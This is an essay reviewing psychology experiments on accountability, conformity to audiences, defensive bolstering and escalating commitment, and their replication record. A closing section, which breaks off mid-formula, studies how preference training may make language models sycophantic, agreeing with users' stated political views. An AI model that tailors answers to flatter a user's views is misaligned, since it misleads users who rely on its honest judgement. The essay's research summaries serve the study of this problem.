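Accountable people made predictions as extreme as other people's when they had only the study hours, and more extreme ones when further facts supported the same conclusion. This suggests they were not just staying near the safe middle of the scale. They used the information they received more fully, but they did not get better at telling which of it mattered.

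Their notes show how this happened. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial, and a third thought that playing sport showed energy, which suggested better grades. Finding several such meanings in trivial details raises the complexity score of an impression. Among participants who received irrelevant facts, those with higher complexity scores made more moderate predictions in both tasks (r = −.46). Complexity explained only part of the effect of accountability, because the effect shrank but did not disappear when the researchers adjusted for complexity.

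Complex thinking therefore made people too unsure about Robert, although in Tetlock and Kim's experiment it made people suitably less confident. It helps when a first impression leaves out something important, but it can hurt when one fact is a good guide and the rest are irrelevant. Researchers can't use a complexity score to distinguish these cases.

It is harder to say whether the participants were being unreasonable, because Robert was invented and no real grade could prove their predictions wrong. Tetlock and Boettger point out that dilution is clearly an error in laboratory tasks with a known right answer, such as judging the contents of a bag of marbles from a sample. But people in conversation normally mention only what is relevant, so participants may have sensibly assumed that a researcher who mentioned Robert's tennis had a reason. Those expecting an interview about how they used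 the information had even more reason to assume this. The experimenters had warned everyone that the information might not be useful, which makes this explanation weaker but doesn't rule it out. Tetlock and Boettger suggest that researchers could test it by varying how they present the facts, so that some participants would be less inclined to treat them as remarks in a conversation.

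## Taking a stand first and then defending it: the 1989 experiment

Everyone in Tetlock's 1983 experiment wrote down their thoughts before answering the questionnaire, so the experiment could not show whether people would have agreed with their partner without that time to think, or how they would have reasoned after answering. In 1989, Tetlock and colleagues reversed the order for half the participants, which let them test all three of the theory's predictions at once.

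### The eight groups

The experiment had 325 participants and covered four issues: affirmative action quotas, tuition at the University of California, capital punishment and a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop making and deploying new nuclear weapons. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight groups, one for each combination of four audiences and two orders of events.

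The control group used code numbers instead of names and heard that researchers at another institution would analyse what they wrote. The other participants expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some knew nothing about this partner's opinions. Some learned that the partner was consistently liberal, supporting affirmative action and the freeze and opposing the death penalty and tuition fees. Others learned that the partner took the conservative side on all four issues.

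Participants in the thoughts-first groups had five minutes to list their thoughts about each issue. They then rated each policy on three seven-point scales, from unfair to fair, foolish to wise and bad to good. Participants in the attitudes-first groups rated the policies first and listed their thoughts afterwards. Both sets of groups knew about the conversation from the start, along with anything they would be told about the partner's politics. The partner would see the ratings, which accountable participants signed, but the researchers promised to keep the written thoughts confidential.

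Accountable participants seem to have taken the coming conversation seriously. They felt more nervous (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) and uncomfortable than the control group, but they also liked the experiment more and had more fun.

### Agreement after time to think

The table gives the average rating across the four issues, from 1 for the most conservative to 7 for the most liberal.

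| Expected partner | Thoughts first | Attitudes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Participants who wrote before rating the policies shifted toward their expected partner's views. Compared with their control group, they were 0.69 points more liberal if they expected a liberal and 0.43 points less liberal if they expected a conservative. Those who rated the policies straight away hardly differed from their control group, whoever they expected to meet.

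Tetlock and colleagues concluded that participants had shifted their opinions by imagining how their partner saw the issues and adopting some of that perspective. The researchers had expected participants to agree almost automatically, out of habit, whether or not they had time to think.

The written thoughts fit this account. Among participants who wrote first, those who expected a liberal listed an average of 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative ones, while those who expected a conservative listed 1.49 and 0.93. When the researchers adjusted for the numbers of liberal and conservative thoughts each person listed, the shift toward the partner became smaller but remained statistically significant, while the difference between the two orders was no longer significant. The arguments people had in mind therefore seem to explain part of the shift, and perhaps why it needed time. The rest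 could come from tact, or from changes that a count misses, since two people can list the same argument and find it unequally convincing.

The same results could also mean that people shifted their stated views deliberately. A person who had already decided to tell a conservative partner that tuition fees were fair could have spent the five minutes collecting reasons for that answer. The thoughts and the rating would then match because the person had planned the answer, and the statistical adjustment would shrink the shift just as much. Planning also takes time, so the lack of a shift in the attitudes-first groups is evidence against a reflex but doesn't show that the shift was sincere. Tetlock later allowed for both possibilities, saying in his interview with Beck that people sometimes move toward the prevailing opinion without being aware of it and sometimes do so deliberately.

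The 1989 results support partial persuasion more strongly than the 1983 results do, because participants' notes, as well as their answers, leaned toward the partner's views. In 1983, the notes shifted much less than the answers.

They also help show whether people were moving toward their partner or only toward the middle of the scale. The thoughts-first control group averaged 4.80, on the liberal side of the midpoint of 4. Participants who expected a liberal partner moved further from the midpoint, whereas a wish to look moderate would have brought them closer to it. Participants who knew nothing about their partner averaged only 0.12 points below the control group, so they did not retreat to the middle either.

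The result is harder to reconcile with the experiments on anticipatory attitude change. In Wood and Quinn's meta-analysis, the average shift disappeared in studies that asked people to write down their thoughts first, but in the 1989 experiment people shifted only if they had done so. The difference may be due to what people were preparing for. Most participants in the older studies expected to hear a speech against their own view, and time to think may have helped them prepare a defence. Someone about to have a conversation has more reason to consider the other person's view. To test this explanation, researchers would have to give people the same time to think before a speech and before a conversation.

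### One-sided reasons after taking a stand

The table gives the average integrative complexity of the written thoughts.

| Expected partner | Thoughts first | Attitudes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who had not yet taken a stand, a partner with unknown views raised complexity from 1.56 to 2.05, significantly above every other group. Complexity rose on all four issues, though not significantly on tuition fees. The overall increase repeated the main result of 1983. Among people who had already rated the policies, the same unknown partner lowered complexity from 1.64 to 1.39. Liberal and conservative partners also lowered it, although the effect of a conservative partner was only just significant.

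The two groups with an unknown partner had heard the same things about the coming conversation, so the 0.66-point difference between them came from whether they had already rated the policies. Before rating them, participants could use an objection to choose a safer position. Afterwards, their partner would see the ratings regardless, so reasons supporting those ratings were more useful. Tetlock and colleagues call this defensive bolstering. Other measures also show it. Participants who rated the policies first listed more liberal thoughts than those who wrote first (2.16 against 1.72), in line with the mostly liberal views of the sample. Their thoughts also matched their ratings more closely, with a correlation between liberal thoughts and liberal ratings of .74, compared with .60 for those who wrote first.

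The researchers had expected a milder form of bolstering in the control group. People are supposed to dislike contradicting themselves even in private, so taking a stand should have simplified their thinking even if no one would ask about it. But control participants' thinking was no less complex after they rated the policies than before. Taking a stand reduced complexity only when people expected to have to justify their position.

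Tetlock and colleagues offer two explanations, which they consider compatible. Expecting to meet someone may make people more self-aware, and so more sensitive to conflicts between their position and their thoughts. People may also be preparing for the conversation. Participants couldn't have written their thoughts to impress the partner, who would never see them, but they could have used them to rehearse. Someone rehearsing a defence may notice a good objection and leave it out. Low complexity after commitment is therefore stronger evidence that people wrote one-sidedly than that they had stopped seeing the other side.

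The contrast with the control group is also less clear than the complexity scores suggest. Control participants who rated the policies first listed 2.26 liberal thoughts on average, compared with 1.75 among those who wrote first. This difference was slightly larger than the one among participants with an unknown partner (2.08 compared with 1.64). Giving even an anonymous answer first may therefore have shifted the reasons people came up with, without making their reasoning measurably simpler.

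Accountable participants had also put their names to ratings that someone else would read, while control participants had given theirs anonymously. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having an answer on record from the effect of expecting to justify it.

### A mostly liberal sample

Participants listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. Tetlock and colleagues think this liberal climate made people less willing to shift toward a conservative partner, which would explain why that shift was smaller than the shift toward a liberal partner.

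In this sample, conservative thoughts often qualified a generally liberal argument, and qualifications raise the complexity score. The number of conservative thoughts a person listed correlated with complexity (r = .34), while the number of liberal thoughts hardly did (r = .07). This makes the thoughts of people who expected a conservative harder to interpret, because a liberal who borrows a few arguments from a conservative partner will produce mixed thoughts without having searched for objections. The researchers calculated the share of each person's thoughts that came from the political side supplying more of them. Among participants who wrote first, this share was 0.74 for those expecting a conservative and 0.75 for those with an unknown partner, compared with 0.82 in the control group. Complexity, which also depends on how a person connects the arguments, better separated those expecting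 a conservative from those with an unknown partner.

The 1983 experiment had suggested that people who resist a known partner's views reason in more complex ways than people who go along. The 1989 experiment replicated only half of this finding. Among participants who expected a liberal, the more conservative ones wrote more complex thoughts (r = .24). Among those who expected a conservative, participants who held to liberal positions wrote thoughts no more complex than the rest (r = −.01). Tetlock and colleagues attribute the difference to the mostly liberal student body, not to how liberals and conservatives think. They argue that a student who disagrees with most people nearby has more reason to anticipate criticism than one who disagrees with a single partner. They could have tested this by repeating the experiment where most students were conservative.

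Personality predicted surprisingly little. The researchers expected people who worry about how others see them to shift most toward a known partner, but social anxiety was almost unrelated to shifting (correlations below .10). This counts slightly against the idea that people shift because they fear disapproval. Dogmatism, a tendency to think in rigid either-or terms, was associated with lower complexity overall (r = −.21), but dogmatic participants were not especially prone to bolstering.

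Social anxiety did seem to affect how people reasoned. Anxious participants wrote more complex thoughts when they had not yet answered and did not know their partner's views. They wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts when they had already answered and expected a conservative partner. The correlations between anxiety and complexity were .38 and .46 in size. Both have a minus sign in the published paper, but the effects are opposite, so one sign must be a misprint. Each correlation comes from about 40 people, and the researchers looked for such correlations across several scales and eight groups, so chance could easily have produced one or two.

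### Answers that other people can see

An older experiment suggests how recording an answer affects people when they don't have to justify it. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), asked 101 students at New York University to say which of three lines was as long as a given line. Each student completed 18 trials with the lines in view and another 18 from memory. The task was easy, but the other participants all gave the same wrong answer on 12 trials in each set, or 24 in total.

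Some students sat in a room with three accomplices of the experimenters, who announced their answers aloud. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button and saw what they took to be the answers of three other students as lights on a panel. Deutsch and Gerard also varied whether students recorded their own judgement before learning what the others thought. Some wrote it on a signed sheet that they would hand in, and some on an unsigned sheet that they would throw away. A further group, tested only behind partitions, wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial. The table gives the average number of times students in each group of 11 to 13 followed the others into an error.

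| Record of the student's own judgement | Face to face | Behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Pad, wiped after each trial | not tested | 3.90 |
| Unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Signed sheet | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Writing the answer on a signed sheet reduced errors by almost two-thirds when students sat together and by more than three-quarters when they sat apart. Deutsch and Gerard explain that people feel conflicting social pressures to agree with others and to stand by their own judgement, and that the second pressure is stronger when other people can hold them to that judgement. As this explanation predicts, students who used the wiped pad made significantly more errors than those who signed a sheet.

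The unsigned sheet fits less well, because nobody was going to collect it and it still worked as well as the signed one. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students who had written something they couldn't erase felt as though others might see it. They had no direct evidence for this, and a lasting record may be enough to commit people even if they are its only readers. The control group in 1989 offers a partial check, because they also wrote down anonymous answers and the complexity of their reasoning did not fall. The check is only partial because Deutsch and Gerard measured whether students kept to their answers, not whether they argued one-sidedly for them.

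Commitment helped these students because their first judgement was usually right and the others were wrong. If the others had been right, commitment would have kept the students from correcting their mistakes. People can also get into the habit of giving way. Students who began with the trials from memory, when they were less sure of themselves, made 5.71 errors across both series, compared with 4.12 among those who began with the lines in view. After following the others on the memory trials, the first group seems to have been more willing to follow them again, even when the lines were visible.

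Deutsch and Gerard's students recorded their judgement before they knew what anyone else thought, so they could not tailor it. But participants in the 1989 experiment already knew their partner's politics when they gave their ratings. They could have adopted the partner's view and then defended it as their own, although those who answered straight away did not.

### More money for a failing policy

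People can commit themselves with money as well as with words. Fox and Staw's 1979 experiment, which Tetlock and colleagues cite as a demonstration of bolstering, examined what managers do when a policy they are responsible for starts to fail. *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti's summary of a 1981 article by Barry Staw, describes the experiment as a simulation in which business students played administrators. Fox and Staw varied whether the administrator's job was secure and whether the policy had met severe resistance. They then measured how much money the students allocated to the policy after it had produced bad results.

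Students who had both an insecure job and a policy that faced severe resistance were the most likely to escalate their commitment, or put more resources into a failing course of action. By the usual standard of rational choice, an administrator should ignore money already spent, because no later choice can recover it, and invest more only if the future benefits are likely to exceed the future costs. But stopping also means admitting that the original decision was a mistake. Staw distinguishes between people's need to appear competent to themselves and to others. The 1979 experiment concerns the second, because the threat to the job and the resistance to the policy both came from other people.

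Tetlock and colleagues describe the result as a difference between accountable and unaccountable people. But Fox and Staw varied how much an administrator had to lose and how much opposition the policy had faced, so their experiment is better evidence about the stakes of accountability than about having to give reasons. A survey of the helpful and harmful effects of accountability by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cites a 1992 study by Simonson and Staw as evidence that accountability can increase commitment to sunk costs.

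The allocations also don't show what the students believed. Someone who will lose their job if a policy fails may have little to lose by spending more on it, because stopping makes failure certain and more spending might prevent it. That gamble could be sensible for the administrator even if it is bad for the organisation, and it requires no self-deception. In the 1989 experiment, by contrast, the written thoughts showed people building a one-sided case, though they may have known it was one-sided.

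Administrators may also be right that their audience wants consistency. In another experiment that Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti summarise, people gave the highest ratings to an administrator who kept to one course and eventually succeeded, and thought less of one who tried different courses until something worked. An administrator who persists in front of such an audience is partly doing what it rewards. The acceptability heuristic and defensive bolstering can then lead to the same behaviour, because the position others will most readily accept is the one the administrator has already taken.

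Staw's article also describes a study in which participants cut their investment when the prospects were bleak, but kept investing large amounts when they could blame the setback on an outside cause and still had some hope of recovering their losses. People seem to need a respectable reason to continue, such as being able to blame an outside cause.

Staw recommended asking outsiders for advice and giving more credit to administrators who experiment. He also suggested that organisations put someone else in charge of allocating the money after a setback. The new person still has to answer for the next decision but has no earlier decision to defend.

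## When people stay independent of an audience they know

Tetlock's 1983 experiment could not show why some participants did not shift their stated views toward those of a partner whose politics they knew. Other researchers have varied some of the factors that might explain this, including what people want from the person they must answer to.

### Getting along or getting it right

Andrew Quinn and Barry Schlenker (2002) thought that accountability makes people conform when they want to get along with others, but could make them more independent when they want to be right. They began with a priming task, meant to bring to mind the goal of getting along with others for some participants and the goal of being accurate for the rest. Everyone then worked on a business decision and learned that another member of their group favoured a particular solution, which was a poor one. Only some participants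 expected to explain their decision to this colleague.

Only the participants who had an accuracy goal and expected to explain themselves stayed independent, and they made better decisions than the other three groups. Those groups, which had only the goal, only the accountability, or neither, leaned toward the colleague's poor solution.

Participants who did not have to explain themselves had little reason to please the colleague, yet they also followed the advice. They probably treated it as a clue to the right answer. Even someone who wants to be accurate may do this, because a colleague's recommendation saves effort and is often correct. Expecting to explain the decision seems to have given participants who wanted to be accurate a reason to check the recommendation instead of trusting it.

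Quinn and Schlenker's result suggests that conformity to a known audience depends on how much people care about approval compared with being right. But the colleague always favoured a poor solution, so careful participants would have rejected it on its merits, and they would have agreed with the colleague if he or she had favoured the best one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that accuracy-minded people resist influence in general, and political questions rarely have an answer that an experimenter can mark as poor. Several well-known priming effects have failed to replicate since 2002, so this result needs an independent replication.

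In 1996, Chen, Shechter and Chaiken compared people who wanted a pleasant conversation with people who wanted to reach an accurate opinion. Participants expected to discuss a debatable issue with a partner who was either for or against it. Those who wanted a pleasant conversation tended to state opinions that matched the partner's. In the second of two studies, those who wanted an accurate opinion weighed the arguments fairly evenly, and the partner's view did not sway them. Those who wanted a pleasant conversation also thought about the arguments, but in a way that favoured the partner's side.

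Thinking harder therefore doesn't protect people from conforming if they are thinking about how to get along. This may help explain why participants in the 1989 experiment shifted only after five minutes of writing down their thoughts. If they used the time to prepare for a friendly conversation, more thought would have brought them closer to their partner's view. Tetlock and colleagues did not vary participants' goals, so this explanation remains untested.

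### Audiences that people have less reason to please

Sedikides and colleagues list three limits on conformity from earlier research. People shift toward an audience only when they know or can guess its views, mostly when the issue doesn't affect them personally, and mainly when the audience controls something they want. The second limit matches the Cialdini experiments. The third suggests that many laboratory studies underestimate conformity at work, because a fellow student has much less power over a participant than a manager over an employee.

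People may also stay independent because they reject the audience. In a passage that Beck quotes, Tetlock and the psychologist Jennifer Lerner warn that people who feel an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them may assert their views "even more vigorously" or disengage from the task. Such people are independent of the audience but aren't necessarily thinking more carefully. Researchers need to look at the quality of people's reasoning or decisions, as well as how far their views are from the audience's, to distinguish this reaction from the independence that Quinn and Schlenker found.

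People can also follow an audience's way of thinking without knowing what conclusion it prefers. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied professional staff at several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertisements. The staff first gave their private judgements of 12 advertisements. They then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Some expected to have to account for their predictions and others did not, and the research was more useful for some than for others. Brown estimated the weight that each person gave to each source of information, using a model that in simplified form is:

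predicted liking = constant + (weight on own judgement × own judgement) + (weight on research × research result)

Accountability had opposite effects in different departments. Among account managers and researchers, whose supervisors tend to favour numbers and analysis, accountable staff gave the research more weight than unaccountable staff did. Among creative staff, whose supervisors tend to favour empathy and personal judgement, accountable staff gave it less. Brown calls this "policy bolstering", because people favour the way of deciding that their own constituency respects. If two departments must agree on an advertisement, making everyone accountable could therefore make them disagree more.

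Brown's staff had not been told what consumers or their supervisors thought of the advertisements, so by Tetlock's definition the right answer was unknown. But they knew what kind of reasoning their supervisors would approve of. People can know how an audience likes them to reason without knowing its opinion, which makes Tetlock's two conditions less distinct outside the laboratory. The staff may not have been adapting to their supervisors, however. People who choose creative work may trust their instincts more than people who choose market research do, and expecting to defend a prediction could make both groups rely on what they already trust.

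When the research was a poor guide, accountable staff relied more on their own judgement, whereas accountable students predicting Robert's grades had let irrelevant facts weaken their predictions. The staff may have differed because they had relevant experience or because they had already formed a judgement. Accountability also made the staff more confident whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas in Tetlock and Kim's experiment it had brought students' confidence more in line with their accuracy.

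### Answering to two audiences that disagree

Someone who must answer to two people with opposite views can't satisfy both by agreeing with them. In *Coping with Accountability Cross-Pressures* (2000), Green, Visser and Tetlock distinguish two responses. People can put a lot of effort into looking for a complex compromise that both audiences could accept, or they can evade the decision with little effort, for example by postponing it or passing it to someone else.

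People can avoid answering only if the situation allows it, as it did for the students who dropped out of Ploger's study. Participants in the 1983 and 1989 experiments had to fill in a questionnaire, so those experiments provide little evidence of how often people would rather not answer. AI assistants that decline to give a political opinion also avoid taking a side, though possibly for a different reason.

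Conflicting audiences are common at work. A manager who rates an employee may have to answer to the employee, who wants a high rating, and to senior managers, who want an accurate one. Mero, Guidice and Brownlee found that people who had to justify their ratings to the person being rated inflated them by emphasising the good parts of the performance. People who answered to the graduate student running the study considered the whole performance and rated it more accurately. Sluga's dissertation on accountability in organisations, *Hour of Judgment*, suggests giving managers a second audience that wants something different, such as a committee that reviews ratings across a company. This could make managers more careful, but the research on cross-pressures suggests it could also lead them to put off difficult ratings or leave those ratings to the committee.

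Politicians face many audiences at once. Tetlock told Beck that checks and balances should in principle encourage complex thought, but that answering to too many people can lead to "analysis paralysis". He also described a 1981 study in which he scored American presidents' statements before and after they took office. The statements became more complex soon after the election. This may be because a new president has to deal with Congress, the courts and other countries as well as with supporters. But speeches are a poor guide to private reasoning, since a candidate may understand an issue well and simplify it to win votes.

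### What Lerner and Tetlock concluded

In 1999, Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce effortful, self-critical thinking when people learn about it before they form an opinion. It also helps if the audience has five features:

- its views are unknown
- it is interested in accuracy
- it cares about how people reach a judgement more than about the result
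- it is reasonably well informed
- it has a legitimate reason to ask for an explanation.

Few situations meet all these conditions, and Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Quinn and Schlenker's experiment, published three years after the review, suggests that the audience's views don't always have to be unknown. Their participants knew what the colleague wanted, and those who cared about accuracy still did better when they expected to explain themselves. Hiding an audience's views may help mainly because people can't simply agree with views they don't know, and a strong wish to be right may keep people from simply agreeing when they do know them.

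The 1999 review concludes that accountability reduces a bias when people have been inattentive or not self-critical enough and need no special training to do better. Accountability has no effect when they lack a skill, such as knowing how to combine probabilities. It can make a bias worse when the mistaken answer is the easiest to justify, or when people use irrelevant information that seems relevant, as in the prediction of Robert's grades. *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (Lerner and Tetlock, 2003) proposes a framework for predicting which of these three outcomes will occur.

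Another question in the review is whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. Tetlock and Kim found that accountability to an unknown audience improved people's predictions only when they were warned of it early, which is good evidence that this kind of accountability changes thinking.

Timing is less informative about known audiences, because time to think also lets people plan a tactful answer. In Chen and colleagues' research, a wish to get along biased how people weighed the arguments, which suggests that it can influence thinking as well as speech. Sluga cites research by Pennington and Schlenker as a reason to doubt that conformity to a known audience is always strategic. But neither finding shows that such a change lasts, and opinions mostly reverted when experimenters cancelled an expected discussion.

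### How well the findings have held up

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of Tetlock's 1983 or 1989 experiment. The FLoRA Replication Atlas' *Studies published in the 1980s*, an online list of findings and attempts to repeat them, had 83 entries in November 2026, none by Tetlock. The 1989 experiment repeated the main results of 1983, but Tetlock ran both. Whether the results would hold up in an independent replication is quite uncertain, since large projects have found that many published results do not replicate. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Did you know this study was replicated?*, one recent project replicated the results of only about half of 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences.

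However, researchers have tested the same ideas in other ways. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) searched for accountability experiments published up to 2016 and included 211 studies with 266 experiments. The most frequent finding was that accountable people take longer to decide. They searched for the words "accountability" and "experiment", so they missed relevant work that used other terms, including the Cialdini experiments and Chen and colleagues' studies. They also covered mainly published work, in which failed experiments are probably underrepresented.

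*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) reports that most of these experiments took place in a laboratory (83 per cent) and most used students (73 per cent). Its own experiment tested a finding from one of Tetlock's other 1983 experiments, that accountability stopped people from giving too much weight to the evidence they saw first. Professional regulators and students worked on a more realistic case with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountable regulators took longer, remembered the information more accurately and did not give too much weight to the evidence they saw last. This supports the idea that accountability makes people more careful, but it isn't an exact replication, because the task and the bias that accountability reduced were both different.

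Other research on unknown audiences is also broadly favourable. In their first experiment, Sedikides and colleagues asked 77 students to grade their own essays on exploring Mars. Students who expected to defend the grades to an accomplished writer gave themselves 6.31 on a 9-point scale, compared with 6.82 for students who graded anonymously. The difference was only borderline statistically significant, but a later experiment found that being identifiable had an effect because people expected to be evaluated and focused more on their own weaknesses, which is close to preemptive self-criticism. Sluga describes many later studies in which accountability reduced biases, such as auditors' tendency to distort new evidence to fit an early preference.

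These studies mostly compare people who must answer to an audience whose views they don't know with people who answer to nobody. They can show that such accountability helps, but not that it helps because the audience's views are unknown. *Accountable for What?* (2021) cites a few studies that compare known with unknown expectations. In these, people who didn't know what was expected of them spent more time on a decision, gathered more information or considered more sides of the problem.

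*Accountable for What?* tested a similar comparison in government work, on the theory that officials know what their audience wants when a rule is precise and have to guess when it is vague. In one online and one classroom experiment, it found only tentative evidence that people put more effort into decisions under general standards, and no evidence that specific standards made them more impartial. This is a weak test of Tetlock's theory, because knowing a rule is different from knowing the opinion of someone you are about to meet.

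The extra care seems to be better established than the rise in integrative complexity. Several teams have found that accountable people spend more time or remember more, but the main evidence on complexity comes from Tetlock and his collaborators, and Ploger did not find the effect. Extra care may also be hard to sustain. Roddel (2021), in *Does accountability always work?*, describes research at the University of Notre Dame on why people who set aside a bias in one decision struggle to do so again in the next. Most laboratory experiments end too soon to detect this difficulty.

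A wider range of methods supports the shift toward a known audience. It appeared in Tetlock's two experiments and in Chen and colleagues' studies, and research on anticipatory attitude change and "saying is believing" found similar adjustments. But its size depends heavily on the circumstances, and the shift can disappear or reverse when people care about the issue or about being accurate. The evidence that people tend to move toward an audience they know is fairly strong, but the claim that they need time to think first depends largely on the 1989 experiment.

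The evidence is weakest on how accountability affects investment in failing projects. In *Deescalation strategies* (1992), the study that the National Academies cite on sunk costs, Simonson and Staw found that people put less money into a failing project when they had to justify how they made decisions, and tended to invest more when they had to answer for the results. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (2021), Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found neither effect. They found neither effect again in a second experiment with more participants and a stronger form of accountability.

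Most of the wider research comparing accountability for methods with accountability for results favours the first, but Sluga notes that almost none of it has been independently replicated. The failed replication therefore also weakens the support for one of the five features in Lerner and Tetlock's list, an audience that cares more about how people reach a judgement than about the result. It is less relevant to defensive bolstering in argument, because Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured how people invested, not the reasons they gave. Tetlock's finding that people write more one-sidedly once they have taken a stand still needs its own replication.

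## How training on human preferences rewards agreement

When a language model agrees with a user because of the user's politics, the usual explanation is that the raters whose choices trained it preferred answers that agreed with their own views. Some data show this preference, but it is fairly weak, and models already agree with users a good deal before preference training begins.

### Invented biographies at each stage of training

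In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues asked models for their views on multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy and language research. Each question came from an invented user who first described themselves, for example as a liberal or a conservative. The models tended to choose the answer that suited the user's description, and the researchers suspected that flaws in human preferences were partly responsible. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia write in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that this study and later ones found that sycophancy tends to rise with model size and often increases after preference training.

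Researchers need copies of a model saved at each stage of training to separate the effect of preference training from that of earlier stages, but companies rarely publish them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose developers had released such copies, using questions from the same sets. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the user's views. A model that ignored the biography would score about 50.

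| Model | Pretrained only | After sample conversations | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

All three models sided with the user more than 70 per cent of the time before any rater had influenced them. This may reflect how pretrained models continue text rather than deference, since a text that begins with a conservative describing their beliefs usually goes on to express conservative opinions. Agreement was higher still after the models had trained on sample conversations, although in SmolLM3 most of this increase came from an extra training stage just before that. Preference training then added nothing in SmolLM3, 2.2 points in OLMo 3 and 7.2 points in Tülu 3, where philosophy questions accounted for most of the change.

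OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, when its developers trained it on tasks whose answers a computer can check. It is unclear why this training would increase agreement, since no rater judges those answers.

Yang and colleagues also ran two other tests, which measured whether models abandon correct answers under pressure and how readily they validate people who ask for personal advice. Across all three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The researchers then looked for an internal pattern of activity associated with agreeing, and measured how strongly each set of training data produced it. Sample conversations and preference data produced it about equally strongly on average, but the models had been trained on 7 to 43 times as many sample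 conversations as preference examples. The highest-scoring datasets were all sample conversations, and those involving personas tended to score especially high.

This is good evidence that preference training is not the main source of agreement in these models, but raters' preferences may still contribute. Developers often have larger models write the sample conversations, and those models have usually had preference training themselves, so a small model could learn raters' tastes indirectly. The three models are also much smaller than the ones most people use. And in all three, the preferred answers in the preference data produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones.

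### What raters' choices reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in a large set of comparisons that Anthropic had used to train its models. Crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. The researchers took 15,000 of these pairs and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more assertive and which better matched the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature mattered with a formula much like the one for a reward model:

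P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature in the crowdworkers' choices. The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices the researchers held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so if two answers were otherwise equal, people would choose the one that matched the user's views at most about 56 per cent of the time. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

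Agreeing with a user is often right, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a preference for sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by using a model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied this to the Anthropic data and two other collections: Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment, which gathered judgements from people in five countries to study diverse values.

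In all three collections, the preferred and rejected answers were most often equally agreeable. Excluding those ties, the more agreeable answer was preferred about 59 per cent of the time in the Anthropic data and in Chatbot Arena, but only 52 per cent of the time in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement was often strongest where users were right, but it persisted elsewhere. On contested moral and interpersonal claims, which most resemble political disagreements, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 19.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 14.7 in the Anthropic data and 3.3 in Community Alignment.

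Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people generally like flattery and models learn it from them. How much raters reward agreement seems to depend on who they are and what the researchers ask them to judge. The Anthropic crowdworkers, for instance, had to choose as if they had written the request, which gave them more reason to favour an answer that takes the user's side.

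Partisans may also prefer neutral answers to ones that take their side. The essay *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* summarises its author's research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer on politically charged questions. Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers best. If raters behave the same way, preference training should favour neutral answers over agreement whenever neutrality is an option. It could still favour agreement when the question forces a choice between two sides, as the Perez questions do.

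When the rater is another model, its written instructions can also lead it to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour agreement, then trained a small model on the judge's scores. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so the problem is confined to certain instructions.

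### How a small preference can grow

Optimisation can enlarge even a small preference like this one. In an invented example, a user has stated a political view, and a language model can give two answers of equal quality, one that agrees and one that doesn't. The reward model gives the agreeing answer a bonus of 0.4, so raters should prefer it 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or 60 per cent, of the time. Before preference training, the language model gives each answer half the time.

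Training looks for the model that maximises

average reward − λ × departure from the starting model

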